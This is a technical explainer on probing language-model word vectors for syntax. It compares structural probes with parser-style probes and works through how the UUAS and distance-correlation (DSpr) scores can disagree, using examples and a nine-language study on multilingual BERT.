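# Choosing a metric when comparing structural probes with parser-style probes of syntax

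## Dependency trees and two ways to train a probe

A syntactic probe is a small model trained to recover a sentence's grammatical structure from a language model's internal vectors. Language models learn from plain text without being shown parse trees, yet they handle grammar well, and a probe is one way to check whether their vectors encode something like a parse tree. Two families of probe are in common use. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, proposed the structural probe, which learns to reproduce the distance between every two words in the tree. A parser-style probe learns only to predict the tree, or each word's head, as an ordinary parser does. The two families do well on different scores, so the choice of score can decide which probe looks better and how much syntax a language model seems to contain.

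### Trees, treebanks and vectors

In a dependency tree, every word except one depends on another word, called its head. *Universal Dependencies* (de Marneffe, Manning and colleagues, 2021) gives the example "the dog chased the cat from the room". The verb "chased" is the root, the one word with no head. "Dog", "cat" and "room" all depend on "chased". Each "the" depends on its noun, and "from" depends on "room", because content words are heads in this scheme and grammatical words attach to them. Each link also has a label, such as subject or object. Removing the labels and directions leaves an undirected tree of eight words and seven links.

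A treebank is a collection of sentences with such trees attached. Annotators draw some of the trees by hand, and programs convert others from older formats. The largest collection comes from Universal Dependencies, an open project whose *Download UD treebanks* page lists 339 treebanks in 186 languages for the November 2025 release. Much of the work on English uses the older Penn Treebank, which includes text from the Wall Street Journal. Researchers treat the tree in the treebank as the right answer and call it the gold tree.

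The tree distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. In the example, "dog" and "chased" are 1 apart, "dog" and "cat" 2, "dog" and "from" 3, and the first "the" and "from" 4. Word order is a poor guide to tree distance. Hewitt's blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* uses the sentence "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", where "store" is right next to "was" but four links from it, while "chef" is one link away. This fits the grammar, since the verb agrees with "chef" and not with the noun just before it.

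A full table of tree distances holds the same information as the undirected tree. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) gives a short proof: joining every pair of words at distance 1 produces the tree, and counting links along its paths recovers the distances. A probe never predicts a distance of exactly 1, so researchers take the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that joins all the words at the lowest total predicted distance. Prim's algorithm finds this tree by starting from any word and repeatedly adding the unlinked word closest to one already in the tree. Only the order of the distances affects the result, so a probe can yield the gold tree even if every distance it predicts is wrong.

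A language model such as BERT, which most early probing work studied, computes a vector for each word at each of its layers. The vector depends on the rest of the sentence as well as on the word, and in base-sized BERT it has 768 numbers. BERT splits some words into pieces, and researchers usually average the pieces' vectors. They then train the probe on the word vectors without changing the language model.

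Hewitt's post acknowledges that a probe cannot settle whether a model has learned syntax, only whether the model encodes syntax in a form that this kind of probe can extract. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) points out that a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from vectors that lose no information, in which case its success reflects the probe's own learning. Researchers therefore tend to keep probes small. But limiting the number and shape of a probe's parameters does not determine its training objective, and the structural probe and its rivals differ in that objective.

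### Training on every distance

The structural probe consists of one matrix, $B$. It has as many columns as the word vectors have numbers, and the researcher chooses how many rows. Multiplying a word's vector by $B$ moves the word into a new space, and the predicted distance between words $i$ and $j$, with vectors $h_i$ and $h_j$, is the squared length of the gap between them there:

$$d_B(i,j)^2 = \lVert B(h_i - h_j) \rVert^2$$

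Training adjusts $B$ so that these numbers match the tree distances $\Delta(i,j)$ in a treebank. For a sentence $s$ of $|s|$ words the loss, meaning the quantity that training pushes down, is

$$\frac{1}{|s|^2}\sum_{i,j}\bigl|\,\Delta(i,j) - d_B(i,j)^2\,\bigr|$$

The training loss adds up the absolute gap between tree distance and predicted distance for every pair of words, then divides the total by the square of the sentence's length. Without this division, long sentences would dominate training because they have far more pairs.

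Hewitt and Manning adopted squared distances because they worked better, and left the reason open. Hall Maudslay and colleagues credit a later explanation to Coenen and colleagues (2019), who looked at how trees fit into ordinary Euclidean space. In the example sentence, "dog", "cat" and "room" are each one link from "chased" and two links from one another. If plain distances had to match these numbers, "chased" would have to lie halfway between "dog" and "cat" and also halfway between "dog" and "room", which would put "cat" and "room" in the same spot. Squared distances can match them if "chased" is at the origin, each of the seven links is a unit vector perpendicular to the others, and each word is at the sum of the links leading to it. By Pythagoras, the squared distance between any two words is then the number of links between them. Taking square roots afterwards changes neither the order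 of the pairs nor the minimum spanning tree, so the choice between plain and squared distances matters for training but not for scoring.

To make their test demanding, Hewitt and Manning hypothesize that a single linear map, the same for all sentences, turns the geometry of the vectors into the geometry of the trees. The vectors would then encode each word's position relative to every other word, not just the identity of its head. They also argue, on practical grounds, that distances are less sensitive than head choices to disagreements among linguists, such as whether "from" should hang from "room" or the other way round. This is partly true, because reversing the link between those two words in the example changes no distance by more than one link, but it does change 15 of the 28 distances.

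Only seven of those 28 pairs are links in the tree. The other 21, at distances 2, 3 or 4, make up three quarters of the terms in the loss. The imbalance grows with length, because a sentence of $n$ words has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs but only $n-1$ links. In a 20-word sentence, 19 of the 190 pairs are links. An error of one unit also adds the same amount to the loss at every distance, even though predicting 2 for a pair at distance 1 may well produce a wrong tree and predicting 8 for a pair at distance 7 probably won't.

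Researchers still use this method. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) applies it with a 64-row matrix at every layer of the models it studies. That is a sensible size, since Hewitt and Manning found that going beyond 64 or 128 rows did not make the trees more accurate. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) uses structural probes to find out which grammatical relations are easy or hard to recover.

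### Training on the tree alone

Hall Maudslay and colleagues kept the matrix and changed the loss. Their reasoning was that if a probe's simplicity lies in its parameters, then a different loss does not make it any less simple. They borrowed one from parsing. McDonald, Pereira and colleagues, in *Non-projective Dependency Parsing using Spanning Tree Algorithms*, had in 2005 treated parsing as a search for the best-scoring tree that connects all the words, and the perceptron probe does the same with distances. Its loss for one sentence is

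$$\sum_{(i,j)\,\in\,\text{gold tree}} d_B(i,j)\;-\;\min_{t}\sum_{(i,j)\,\in\,t} d_B(i,j)$$

where $t$ ranges over all the trees that could connect the words. The first sum is the total predicted length of the gold tree. The second is the length of the current minimum spanning tree. At each training step the program computes that spanning tree and compares it with the gold one. Links that the two trees share cancel out. Training then shortens the gold links that the predicted tree missed and lengthens the wrong links that it chose instead.

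The loss can never be negative, because the gold tree cannot be shorter than the shortest tree. It reaches zero as soon as the gold tree is the shortest, and the sentence then provides no further training signal. Suppose a probe places all seven linked pairs of the example at 1.0 and the other 21 pairs at 1.1 (eight points can be arranged this way, given enough dimensions). The gold tree has length 7.0 and every other tree at least 7.1, so the loss is zero. Yet the first "the" and "from", which are four links apart, are as far from each other as "dog" and "cat", which are two links apart. If "dog" and "cat" were moved to 1.2, the order of these two pairs would be backwards and the loss would still be zero. The structural probe's loss would be high for the original 1.0-and-1.1 arrangement, with gaps adding up to 36.9 over the 28 pairs before the division. Hall Maudslay and colleagues also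 note that the perceptron probe only needs to mark each pair as near or far, and Prim's algorithm can then recover the tree.

The distances between words that are far apart in the tree are still constrained, because all the distances come from one matrix and from real word vectors. Two words joined by a short chain of short links cannot end up very far apart. But this only limits how large a distance can be, and the loss doesn't stop words with many links between them from lying close together.

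The loss also doesn't fix the scale of the predicted distances. If $B$ is all zeros, every word maps to the same point and every tree has length zero, so the loss is zero even though the probe has learned nothing. Similarly, halving all the predicted distances halves the loss without correcting a single link. In *A Tutorial on Energy-Based Learning*, LeCun, Chopra and colleagues (2006) describe a major deficiency of perceptron losses in general, which is that they have no mechanism for creating a gap between the right answer and the wrong ones, so training may settle on a solution where all answers score alike. McDonald and colleagues had guarded against this by requiring the correct tree to beat each competitor by a margin that grew with the competitor's number of wrong heads. The 2020 loss has no margin. The trained probe evidently didn't collapse, since it recovered trees well, but its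 predicted distances have no unit, so a distance of 3 does not mean three links.

One reviewer of the 2020 paper objected to using trees in training, because a probe trained to find trees from the start can no longer show that the vectors already contained them. Hall Maudslay and colleagues replied that the structural probe trains on the same trees, rewritten as tables of distances. The reply seems right about the supervision, but it doesn't address Hewitt and Manning's other point, that matching every distance is a stricter claim about the vectors than getting the links right.

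### Training on each word's head

Other parser-style probes do without the tree and treat each word separately. The head-word probe goes back to *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019), which trained a small classifier to give, for each word, the probability that each other word in the sentence is its head. The classifier's input was BERT's attention weights, which record how much each word draws on every other word when the model computes the next layer. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to word vectors and ran it alongside the structural probe on 32 language models. Their version again learns a matrix and measures distances after applying it. The candidates for a word's head are all the other words plus an artificial ROOT. The loss is cross-entropy, the standard loss for multiple-choice problems, which falls as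 the probability of the right choice rises.

Cross-entropy penalizes the all-zero matrix. When every distance is zero, all candidates are equally likely, so the loss for a word with $N$ candidates is $\log N$, well above zero. The loss keeps falling as the gap between the correct head and the other candidates widens. Like the perceptron loss, it doesn't depend on the order of the other candidates. It also affects the lengths of the links, because distance is symmetric and headship isn't. If the nearest candidate counts as the head, "dog" must be closer to "chased" than to its own dependent "the", and "chased" must be closer to ROOT than to "dog". Links therefore have to get shorter towards the root, whereas in the gold tree they all have length 1.

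Hewitt and Liang's bilinear edge probe scores each candidate head $j$ for word $i$ directly, as $h_j^\top A h_i$, instead of using distances. $A$ is a learned matrix, and the scores are turned into probabilities over the words of the sentence. $A$ need not be symmetric, so "chased" can score high as the head of "dog" and low as its dependent. The probe picks each word's head independently, so the choices may not form a tree. Hewitt and Manning's reviewers had suggested a similar probe. Hewitt and Manning agreed that some deep network would almost certainly parse better than their method, but replied that they had not set out to test parsing performance.

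The structural probe and the perceptron probe offer the cleanest contrast because they have the same matrix and differ in the loss. Hall Maudslay and colleagues trained both on the vectors of multilingual BERT. The perceptron probe scored higher in seven of nine languages on UUAS, the share of gold links that the predicted tree contains. The structural probe scored higher in all nine on DSpr, the rank correlation between predicted and gold tree distances. These results leave open which score, if either, measures how much syntax the vectors hold.

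## How the two scores are calculated and when they must disagree

A trained distance probe assigns a distance to every pair of words in a sentence. UUAS and DSpr both depend only on the order of these distances, so doubling every distance changes neither score. UUAS depends on which pairs are close enough to end up in the minimum spanning tree, while DSpr depends on how all the pairs rank from nearest to farthest.

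### UUAS and DSpr step by step

Hewitt and Manning calculate UUAS from the minimum spanning trees of the test sentences:

$$\text{UUAS} = \frac{\text{gold links found in the predicted trees}}{\text{all gold links}}$$

They leave out punctuation, as is standard. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* calculates the share over all the gold links in a section of the corpus, so longer sentences count for more, in proportion to their number of links.

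DSpr uses Spearman's rank correlation, which replaces the numbers in two lists with their ranks, gives tied numbers the average of the ranks they occupy, and computes the ordinary correlation between the ranks. The result is 1 when the lists have the same order and −1 when the order is reversed. For each word, Hewitt and Manning correlate its gold distances to the words of its sentence with its predicted distances to the same words. They average these correlations over all sentences of the same length, and then over the 46 lengths from 5 to 50 words. They chose this range to avoid short, simple sentences and very long, rare ones. They mention ignoring punctuation for UUAS but not for DSpr, so DSpr apparently includes it.

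Averaging alone can make the two scores disagree. Suppose a test set has 300 sentences of 20 words and 3 sentences of 45 words. DSpr gives the two lengths equal weight, so each 45-word sentence counts 100 times as much as a 20-word one. Pooled UUAS gives each edge equal weight, so a 45-word sentence counts only 44/19 times as much, or a little over twice. A probe that does badly on long sentences will therefore lose more on DSpr than on pooled UUAS.

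### A correct order gives the correct tree, but not the reverse

Hall Maudslay and colleagues proved that trees and tables of tree distances match one to one. The correct order of all the distances is enough to recover the tree. Hewitt and Manning's per-word DSpr compares only distances that start from the same word, which is a weaker requirement, but a perfect order for every word still guarantees the gold tree. In "The cat chased a mouse", the links are The–cat, cat–chased, chased–mouse and a–mouse. To avoid joining "The" and "a", which are four links apart, a probe must place them farther apart than the words in each link on the path between them, such as cat–chased. If the order from "a" is correct, "cat" is closer to "a" than "The" is. If the order from "cat" is correct, "chased" is closer to "cat" than "a" is. Therefore, cat–chased is shorter than The–a. The same reasoning works for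 any unlinked pair and any link on the path between them.

A correct predicted tree, however, doesn't guarantee a perfect DSpr. Leaving ties aside, the predicted tree matches the gold tree exactly when the predicted distance between each unlinked pair of words is greater than that of every link on the gold path between them. This condition doesn't compare unlinked pairs with each other, but DSpr does, and most of the pairs it ranks are unlinked. They make up $1 - 2/n$ of the pairs in a sentence of $n$ words, which is 60% at 5 words, the shortest length in DSpr, and 96% at 50 words, the longest.

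### A worked example

Two made-up probes predict distances between the words in "The cat chased a mouse". Probe A gives linked words a squared distance of 1.0, words two links apart 1.3, words three apart 1.2 and words four apart 1.1, so it ranks the unlinked pairs in exactly the reverse of the correct order. Five points in four dimensions can have these distances. Probe B uses no grammatical information and predicts the number of positions between the two words. For simplicity, the table ranks all ten pairs together.

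| Pair | Tree distance (rank) | Probe A (rank) | Probe B (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The–cat | 1 (2.5) | 1.0 (2.5) | 1 (2.5) |
| cat–chased | 1 (2.5) | 1.0 (2.5) | 1 (2.5) |
| chased–mouse | 1 (2.5) | 1.0 (2.5) | 2 (6) |
| a–mouse | 1 (2.5) | 1.0 (2.5) | 1 (2.5) |
| The–chased | 2 (6) | 1.3 (9) | 2 (6) |
| cat–mouse | 2 (6) | 1.3 (9) | 3 (8.5) |
| chased–a | 2 (6) | 1.3 (9) | 1 (2.5) |
| The–mouse | 3 (8.5) | 1.2 (6.5) | 4 (10) |
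| cat–a | 3 (8.5) | 1.2 (6.5) | 2 (6) |
| The–a | 4 (10) | 1.1 (5) | 3 (8.5) |

Probe A's four shortest distances are the four gold links, so its UUAS is 100%. Probe B's minimum spanning tree joins each word to the next. Three of its links (The–cat, cat–chased and a–mouse) are correct, but it has chased–a instead of chased–mouse, so its UUAS is 75%.

To calculate the correlation, we first subtract the average rank, 5.5, from every rank. In the gold column, the four links become −3, the three pairs at distance 2 become 0.5, the two pairs at distance 3 become 3, and the last pair becomes 4.5. The squares of these numbers add up to 36 + 0.75 + 18 + 20.25 = 75. The squares in the other two rank columns also add up to 75, so each column's correlation with the gold column is the sum of the products of their paired numbers, divided by 75.

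For probe A, grouping the pairs by tree distance:

$$\frac{4(-3)(-3) + 3(0.5)(3.5) + 2(3)(1) + (4.5)(-0.5)}{75} = \frac{36 + 5.25 + 6 - 2.25}{75} = \frac{45}{75} = 0.60$$

For probe B, going down the table:

$$\frac{9 + 9 - 1.5 + 9 + 0.25 + 1.5 - 1.5 + 13.5 + 1.5 + 13.5}{75} = \frac{54.25}{75} \approx 0.72$$

Probe A, which finds every link, therefore has a lower correlation than probe B, which only counts words. The per-word method gives the same ranking, with averages of 0.59 for A and 0.70 for B if each word's zero distance to itself is left out. Half of B's total comes from two pairs, The–mouse and The–a. Word position can be badly wrong about a single pair, but words at opposite ends of a sentence tend to be far apart in the tree, which raises the correlation over all pairs.

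This sentence has 35 comparisons between word pairs at different tree distances. Probe A correctly orders all 24 that compare a linked pair with an unlinked pair, and gets the other 11 backwards. Recovering the gold tree requires only 16 of those 24 to be correct.

Longer sentences allow much larger disagreements. Suppose the gold tree of a 20-word sentence is a simple chain, with each word linked to the next, and a probe predicts every distance correctly except that it places linked words 2.5 apart instead of 1. Words two links apart are now the closest pairs, so the minimum spanning tree joins every second word. It contains 18 wrong links and one gold link, which gives a UUAS of 5%, yet the pooled correlation is 0.99. If a probe instead gives linked words the shortest distances but ranks all other pairs in reverse order, UUAS is 100% and the correlation is −0.46. Both cases are possible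 in Euclidean space, given enough dimensions. I would not expect real word vectors to produce either, but they show how little one score constrains the other.

### Turning distances back into a tree

Hall Maudslay and colleagues added a variant, here called tree-rebuilt DSpr, to score a probe's tree separately from its raw distances. They run Prim's algorithm to get the predicted tree, then count the links between every pair of words with the Floyd–Warshall algorithm, which finds the shortest path between every two points in a network. They then correlate these new distances with the gold ones. They expected this to help the perceptron probe most, because its loss rewards only the tree. The nine-language comparison gives some evidence of how far it did.

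In the worked example, probe A's correlation rises from 0.60 to 1.00 because its tree is the gold tree. Probe B's stays at 0.72 because counting links along its chain gives back the word positions it started with. The rankings by correlation and UUAS now agree.

Rebuilding the tree can also make good distances worse. In the 20-word chain with links at 2.5, the only gold link in the predicted tree might be between words 1 and 2. Words 19 and 20, which are neighbours in the gold tree, would then be 19 links apart.

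Tree-rebuilt DSpr and UUAS depend on the same predicted tree, but they weight its mistakes differently. UUAS counts every missed link equally, whereas the effect of a missed link on tree-rebuilt DSpr depends on how many paths run through it. In a 20-word tree, a link that attaches a single word at the edge lies on 19 of the 190 paths, and a link that joins two halves of ten words lies on 100. Equal weighting also has a drawback. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) point out in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* that single-number scores in general can hide mistakes on a few hard links among many easy ones, and the hard links may be more revealing.

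### Why a perfect probe can score below 1

Gold distances are whole numbers, so many of them are tied. A probe's distances are real numbers and almost never tie exactly. Even if a probe gets every comparison between unequal distances right, it will put some order on pairs that ought to be equal, and this lowers the correlation. For $N$ pooled pairs, with $t_k$ of them at tree distance $k$, the highest value that a probe without ties can reach is

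$$\sqrt{1 - \frac{\sum_k (t_k^3 - t_k)}{N^3 - N}}$$

In the five-word sentence this is $\sqrt{1 - 90/990}$, or about 0.95. If tiny random differences replaced the exact ties in probes A and B, their correlations would average about 0.57 and 0.69.

The ceiling depends on the shape of the tree. In a 20-word chain it is above 0.99. If 19 words all depend directly on the twentieth, 171 of the 190 pairs are tied at distance 2, and the ceiling is 0.52. The per-word method has the same problem with different numbers (the ceiling for the five-word sentence becomes 0.96). The effect also occurs in other kinds of data. *Spearman's rho for zero-inflated count data* (2025) notes that the attainable range for discrete values is generally narrower than −1 to 1 and depends on their distribution, so the coefficient alone may mislead.

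Two probes tested on the same sentences have the same maximum raw DSpr, so comparing them is still fair. Comparing DSpr between languages or treebanks is less safe, because their trees may differ in shape. Raw and tree-rebuilt DSpr are not quite comparable either. Distances counted along a tree are whole numbers that can tie, so tree-rebuilt DSpr can reach 1. On the five-word sentence, rebuilding the tree would alone raise the score of a probe with a perfect order from 0.95 to 1.00.

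The two scores also differ in what they would be by chance. Unrelated distances give an expected correlation of 0, whereas a tree picked at random from all possible trees contains on average $2/n$ of the gold links. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* reports peak values of 0.65 to 0.76 for the distance correlation and 0.56 to 0.67 for UUAS across its models. The higher correlations do not mean that the probes recovered distances better than links.

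### Adding direction and labels

Neither score tests which word of a linked pair is the head. Hewitt and Manning handled this with a second probe, trained on depth, the number of links between a word and the root. It learns another matrix, under which the squared length of a word's vector approximates its depth. One of its scores, root accuracy, is the share of sentences in which the word with the smallest predicted depth is the gold root, again ignoring punctuation. The other, depth correlation (NSpr), is the Spearman correlation between predicted and gold depths within a sentence, averaged first over sentences of the same length and then over lengths 5 to 50.

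Once an undirected tree has a root, every link has a direction, away from the root. Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and Plank (2022), in *Probing for Labeled Dependency Trees*, used this to build a full parser from two matrices. One matrix comes from a structural probe, and the other classifies each word by its relation to its head. The parser picks the word most likely to have the label "root" as the root, then grows the tree outwards from it by shortest distance, giving each new word its most likely label.

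A parser-style probe's output can be scored like any parser's. UAS, the unlabelled attachment score, is the share of words with the right head. LAS, the labelled attachment score, also requires the right relation. Universal Dependencies' *Evaluation* page, written for a parsing competition, defines a version of LAS that includes punctuation and compares only the general type of each label, so a relative clause only has to be marked as a clause modifying a noun. Because the competing systems also had to split the text into words, this LAS is the harmonic mean of two shares: correct relations divided by the number of words the system produced, and correct relations divided by the number of gold words. Probes normally start from the gold words, which makes the two shares equal.

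A wrong root can lower UAS a lot without affecting UUAS. If a probe finds all four links of "The cat chased a mouse" but takes "cat" as the root, then "cat" and "chased" both have the wrong head and UAS is 60%. With "a" as the root, three words have the wrong head and UAS is 40%. UUAS is 100% in both cases. Agarwal and colleagues also computed the two scores over different sets of links. They left punctuation and the root relation out of UUAS for their structural probe, but they trained their head-word probe on every word and punctuation mark, including the root, and scored it by UAS. The head-word probe's UAS was generally higher than the other probes' UUAS, and they attribute this to the head-word probe having learned direction. That may be right, but the two percentages have different denominators. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues kept punctuation in both training and scoring, unlike earlier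 work on probes, so their figures are not directly comparable with the older ones either.

Direction and labels make the task far larger. By Cayley's formula there are $n^{n-2}$ undirected trees on $n$ words, which for five words is $5^3 = 125$. Any of the five words can be the root, giving 625 directed trees. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell count 36 possible labels for each of the four links, so the number of directed and labelled trees is

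$$5 \cdot 5^3 \cdot 36^4 = 1{,}049{,}760{,}000$$

Nearly all of the increase comes from the labels. For a five-word sentence, adding direction multiplies the number of trees by only five, but it halves the score expected from guessing, from an average UUAS of 40% for a random undirected tree to an average UAS of 20% for a random directed one. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell argue that the small number of undirected trees makes it easier for a probe to exploit the fact that some trees are much more common than others. Their argument applies equally to DSpr and UUAS, since both are scores for undirected trees.

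### Where undirected scoring came from

Undirected scores were in use long before probes, in unsupervised parsing, where a program has to work out dependency trees from sentences without seeing gold trees. In *Corpus-Based Induction of Syntactic Structure* (2004), Klein and Manning reported both directed and undirected accuracy. They included the undirected figure because it allowed comparison with earlier work and, more importantly, because it partly hid the effect of choices on which grammarians differ, such as whether "can" or "eat" is the head in "can eat".

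On English sentences of up to ten words, their model found 43.2% of directed and 63.7% of undirected dependencies. It disagreed with the gold trees most often by making "the" the head of "the dog", an analysis that many linguists defend. When they changed the gold trees to match, the directed score rose by 12.5 points and the undirected score by only 4.2, because undirected scoring had already removed much of the penalty for this disagreement, though not all of it.

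Ignoring direction also raised the score of a rule that linked neighbouring words, relative to random trees. On the same English sentences, the rule beat random trees by 3.5 points with direction and by 11.1 without. On Chinese, it scored 5.7 points below random trees with direction and level with them without. Probe B has the same advantage in the worked example, where it gets credit for three of the four links by linking neighbours.

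In *Neutralizing Linguistically Problematic Annotations in Unsupervised Dependency Parsing Evaluation*, Schwartz, Abend and colleagues (2011) explained why undirected scoring still penalizes some differences in convention. Suppose the gold tree for "I want to eat" makes "want" the head of "eat" and "eat" the head of "to". A parser that prefers "to" as the head of "to eat" reverses the link between those two words, but it also has to link "want" to "to" instead of "eat", which undirected scoring counts as an error. Their alternative, Neutral Edge Direction, accepts a word's predicted head if it is the word's gold head, its gold dependent or the head of its gold head. To test it, they compared two standard ways of converting the same Wall Street Journal sentences into dependency trees. The two sets agreed on 85.6% of heads, on 90.3% under undirected scoring and on 95.3% under their measure.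 Neither set is wrong, so the choice of convention can change an undirected score by roughly ten points.

Schwartz and colleagues did not recommend using their measure alone, because the direction of a dependency sometimes matters. For example, hardly anyone disputes that "house" is the head of "big house", so a parser that makes "big" the head is wrong.

Short sentences give little support to Hewitt and Manning's argument that distances are less sensitive to disputed heads. In "the dog chased the cat from the room", a probe that perfectly followed the other convention, with "from" as the head of "room", would have a UUAS of 86% (six of the seven gold links) and a pooled distance correlation of 0.83. In "I want to eat", the equivalent change gives a UUAS of 67% and a correlation of only 0.43. The correlation drops because moving one attachment changes every path that passes through it. This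 effect should shrink in longer sentences, but one missed link also lowers UUAS by less.

### What the mathematics cannot settle

The calculations show which patterns of distances each score rewards, but only measurements on a language model's vectors can show which pattern those vectors contain. Euclidean space allows squared distances that match the tree exactly, but it also allows probe A's, which mark links and order all other pairs backwards, and probe B's, which follow word order.

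Even then, a probe's distances depend on its training as well as on the vectors. Training with the perceptron loss would stop at probe A's distances even if another matrix could put the distances between the same word vectors in the right order. A low DSpr for a parser-style probe is therefore weak evidence that the vectors lack information about distance, and a low UUAS for a structural probe is weak evidence that they lack information about links. High scores on new sentences are more informative because they show that at least one matrix can extract the pattern. However, the pattern need not be syntax, as probe B's 0.72 illustrates.

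## The nine-language comparison of the structural probe with a parser

A probe's distances may depend on its loss as well as on the vectors, and one way to see the effect of the loss is to train two probes on the same vectors. Hall Maudslay and colleagues did this in 2020 with the structural probe and the perceptron probe, a very small dependency parser. They wanted to know whether probing needs its own methods or can borrow them from parsing. They argued that when a method is unfamiliar, it is hard to tell whether a result is about the language model or the measuring tool.

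### Design

The vectors came from the final layer of multilingual BERT, a 12-layer, 110-million-parameter model trained on the Wikipedias of 104 languages. The nine languages were Arabic, Basque, Czech, English, Finnish, Japanese, Korean, Tamil and Turkish. For each language, the researchers took the largest treebank in version 2.4 of Universal Dependencies, dropped one-word sentences and sentences of more than 50 words, and kept at most 12,000 of the rest. They split these 8:1:1 into training, tuning and test sets.

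For each probe and language, the researchers tried random combinations of three settings: the number of rows in the matrix $B$ that both probes learn, the learning rate, and the dropout rate, which is the share of values randomly switched off during training to discourage memorization. They kept the combination with the lowest loss on the tuning sentences, so they tuned the structural probe for predicting distances and the perceptron probe for its own tree loss.

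The two probes' matrices may also differ in size, because the search chose the number of rows separately for each probe. Unlike the structural probe's loss, the perceptron loss does not correct for sentence length, so it gives more weight to a long sentence with many wrong links.

Tuning may also have hurt the perceptron probe's results. Its loss shrinks whenever all the distances shrink, so the probe with the lowest loss on the tuning sentences could have short distances and mediocre trees. If so, its UUAS results understate what the method can do.

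### Results

| Score | Which probe scored higher | Size of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| UUAS | Perceptron probe in seven of nine languages | 11.1 points in English |
| DSpr | Structural probe in all nine | Especially large in Arabic and Japanese |
| Tree-rebuilt DSpr | Almost level | 0.0006 on average, in the perceptron probe's favour |

If each language were a coin toss, the perceptron probe would win at least seven of the nine about 9% of the time, so the count alone is not overwhelming evidence. It would lose all nine only 0.2% of the time. But a count ignores the size of the wins. An English test set of this size contains well over 10,000 links, so a different sample of sentences would be very unlikely to remove a gap of 11.1 points. The researchers report no significance tests.

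Hall Maudslay and colleagues did not find the reversal surprising, since each probe won on the score closest to its training objective. Both probes are trained over the same set of matrices, since a matrix with fewer rows is equivalent to a larger one whose extra rows are all zero. So in English, some matrix in that set recovers 11.1 points more of the links than the one the structural probe learned, and in every language, some matrix orders the distances better than the one the perceptron probe learned. Neither probe's score is therefore an upper limit on what a linear map can extract from these vectors.

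The rebuilt scores are harder to interpret. The perceptron probe's lead almost disappears, even though a tree with more gold links might be expected to give better distances. The researchers' explanation is that neither probe always finds the gold tree, and the parser's remaining errors then have a large effect.

A made-up six-word sentence, whose gold tree is a chain from word 1 to word 6, shows how this can happen. One predicted tree misses only the link between words 3 and 4 and joins words 1 and 6 instead. Its UUAS is 80%, but words 3 and 4 are at opposite ends of the chain, and the correlation between its distances and the gold ones is only 0.18. Another predicted tree links the words in the order 2, 1, 4, 3, 6, 5. Its UUAS is 60%, but no distance is wrong by more than two links, and the correlation is 0.45. The perceptron probe may make fewer mistakes than the structural probe but make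 them on links that more paths run through. This is a guess, because the researchers did not break down the mistakes by their place in the tree.

The probes could still have differed in individual languages despite an average gap of 0.0006, since leads in opposite directions would cancel out. The average also doesn't show how much of the change came from the perceptron probe's distances getting better and how much, if any, from the structural probe's getting worse.

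### Why Arabic and Japanese stood out

The perceptron probe's DSpr was particularly low in Japanese and Arabic. This surprised the researchers, because these languages have the largest Wikipedias of the nine after English, with about 1.2 and 1.0 million articles, compared with 125,000 for Tamil. They speculated that the Japanese and Arabic treebanks have longer sentences on average.

Treebank statistics fit this idea, more clearly for Arabic than for Japanese. Universal Dependencies' *UD Arabic PADT* page lists 282,384 tokens in 7,664 sentences, or about 37 per sentence. The average is about the same in a larger Arabic treebank, according to the *UD Arabic NYUAD* page. Figures on the *UD Japanese BCCWJ* and *UD English EWT* pages work out to 22 and 15 tokens per sentence. These numbers are for current releases, and the 50-word limit would have lowered the Arabic average in the experiment.

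However, having more long sentences should not by itself lower DSpr as Hewitt and Manning defined it, because each sentence length counts equally. If the 2020 comparison followed the same procedure, some other difference between the treebanks must be part of the explanation.

Tree height is a plausible candidate. *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?* (Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2020) reports the longest path from the root to any word in treebanks from the same release. The average was 7.20 links in Arabic, 4.40 in Japanese, and between 3.01 and 3.86 in Basque, English, Finnish, Korean and Turkish. Czech and Tamil were not included. A taller tree has a wider range of distances to put in order, and the perceptron loss does not reward getting that order right. But longer sentences also tend to have taller trees, so these averages cannot separate the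 effect of height from that of length.

Whatever the cause, the problem was in the perceptron probe's raw distances. Rebuilding the trees almost eliminated the gap in both languages, so the perceptron probe's trees can't have been much worse than the structural probe's.

Arabic tree distances also don't seem hard to find in multilingual BERT. *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT* (Chi, Hewitt and Manning, 2020) trained structural probes on that model in 11 languages. Arabic had a DSpr of 0.822, compared with an average of 0.824. The paper used a different layer and did not test Japanese. For Arabic, at least, the perceptron probe's low DSpr is therefore much better evidence about the loss used to train the probe than about the language model.

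### The case for UUAS

Hall Maudslay and colleagues tentatively recommended UUAS, partly because it showed a clear advantage for the parser while tree-rebuilt DSpr showed no clear difference. They took this to suggest that getting distances from a good tree may be easier than getting a tree from good distances.

The rebuilt scores are only indirect evidence for this. The gap of 0.0006 is between two sets of rebuilt distances, and rebuilding discards everything in the structural probe's distances that its tree does not preserve. A direct test would compare the perceptron probe's rebuilt distances with the structural probe's raw distances, which its loss optimizes. That test would still need some care, because ties give rebuilt distances a small advantage.

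Their other reason was that researchers already understand UUAS well from its use in parsing. This is a practical advantage because researchers know its weaknesses, such as the credit it gives for linking neighbouring words. But their knowledge comes mostly from comparing parsers, where the aim is to get the tree right. A score that ranks parsers well may not be a good measure of what a language model's vectors contain.

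More broadly, the paper proposes that researchers who introduce a metric should explain and demonstrate why it is worthwhile. They should also study the metric separately from any particular language model, so that readers know which of the two a result is about. This rule seems sensible, and it also applies to tree-rebuilt DSpr, which the same paper introduced. The researchers did give a reason for that metric, which is that rebuilding turns a near-or-far pattern into a full ranking. Hewitt and Manning had also given reasons for using distances, so the dispute is over whether those reasons are good enough.

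The paper concludes that the perceptron probe is the better tool for syntactic probing because it finds more syntax in BERT as measured by UUAS. That conclusion is only as strong as the case for using UUAS. Someone who preferred DSpr could use the same experiment to choose the structural probe, which scores higher on DSpr in all nine languages.

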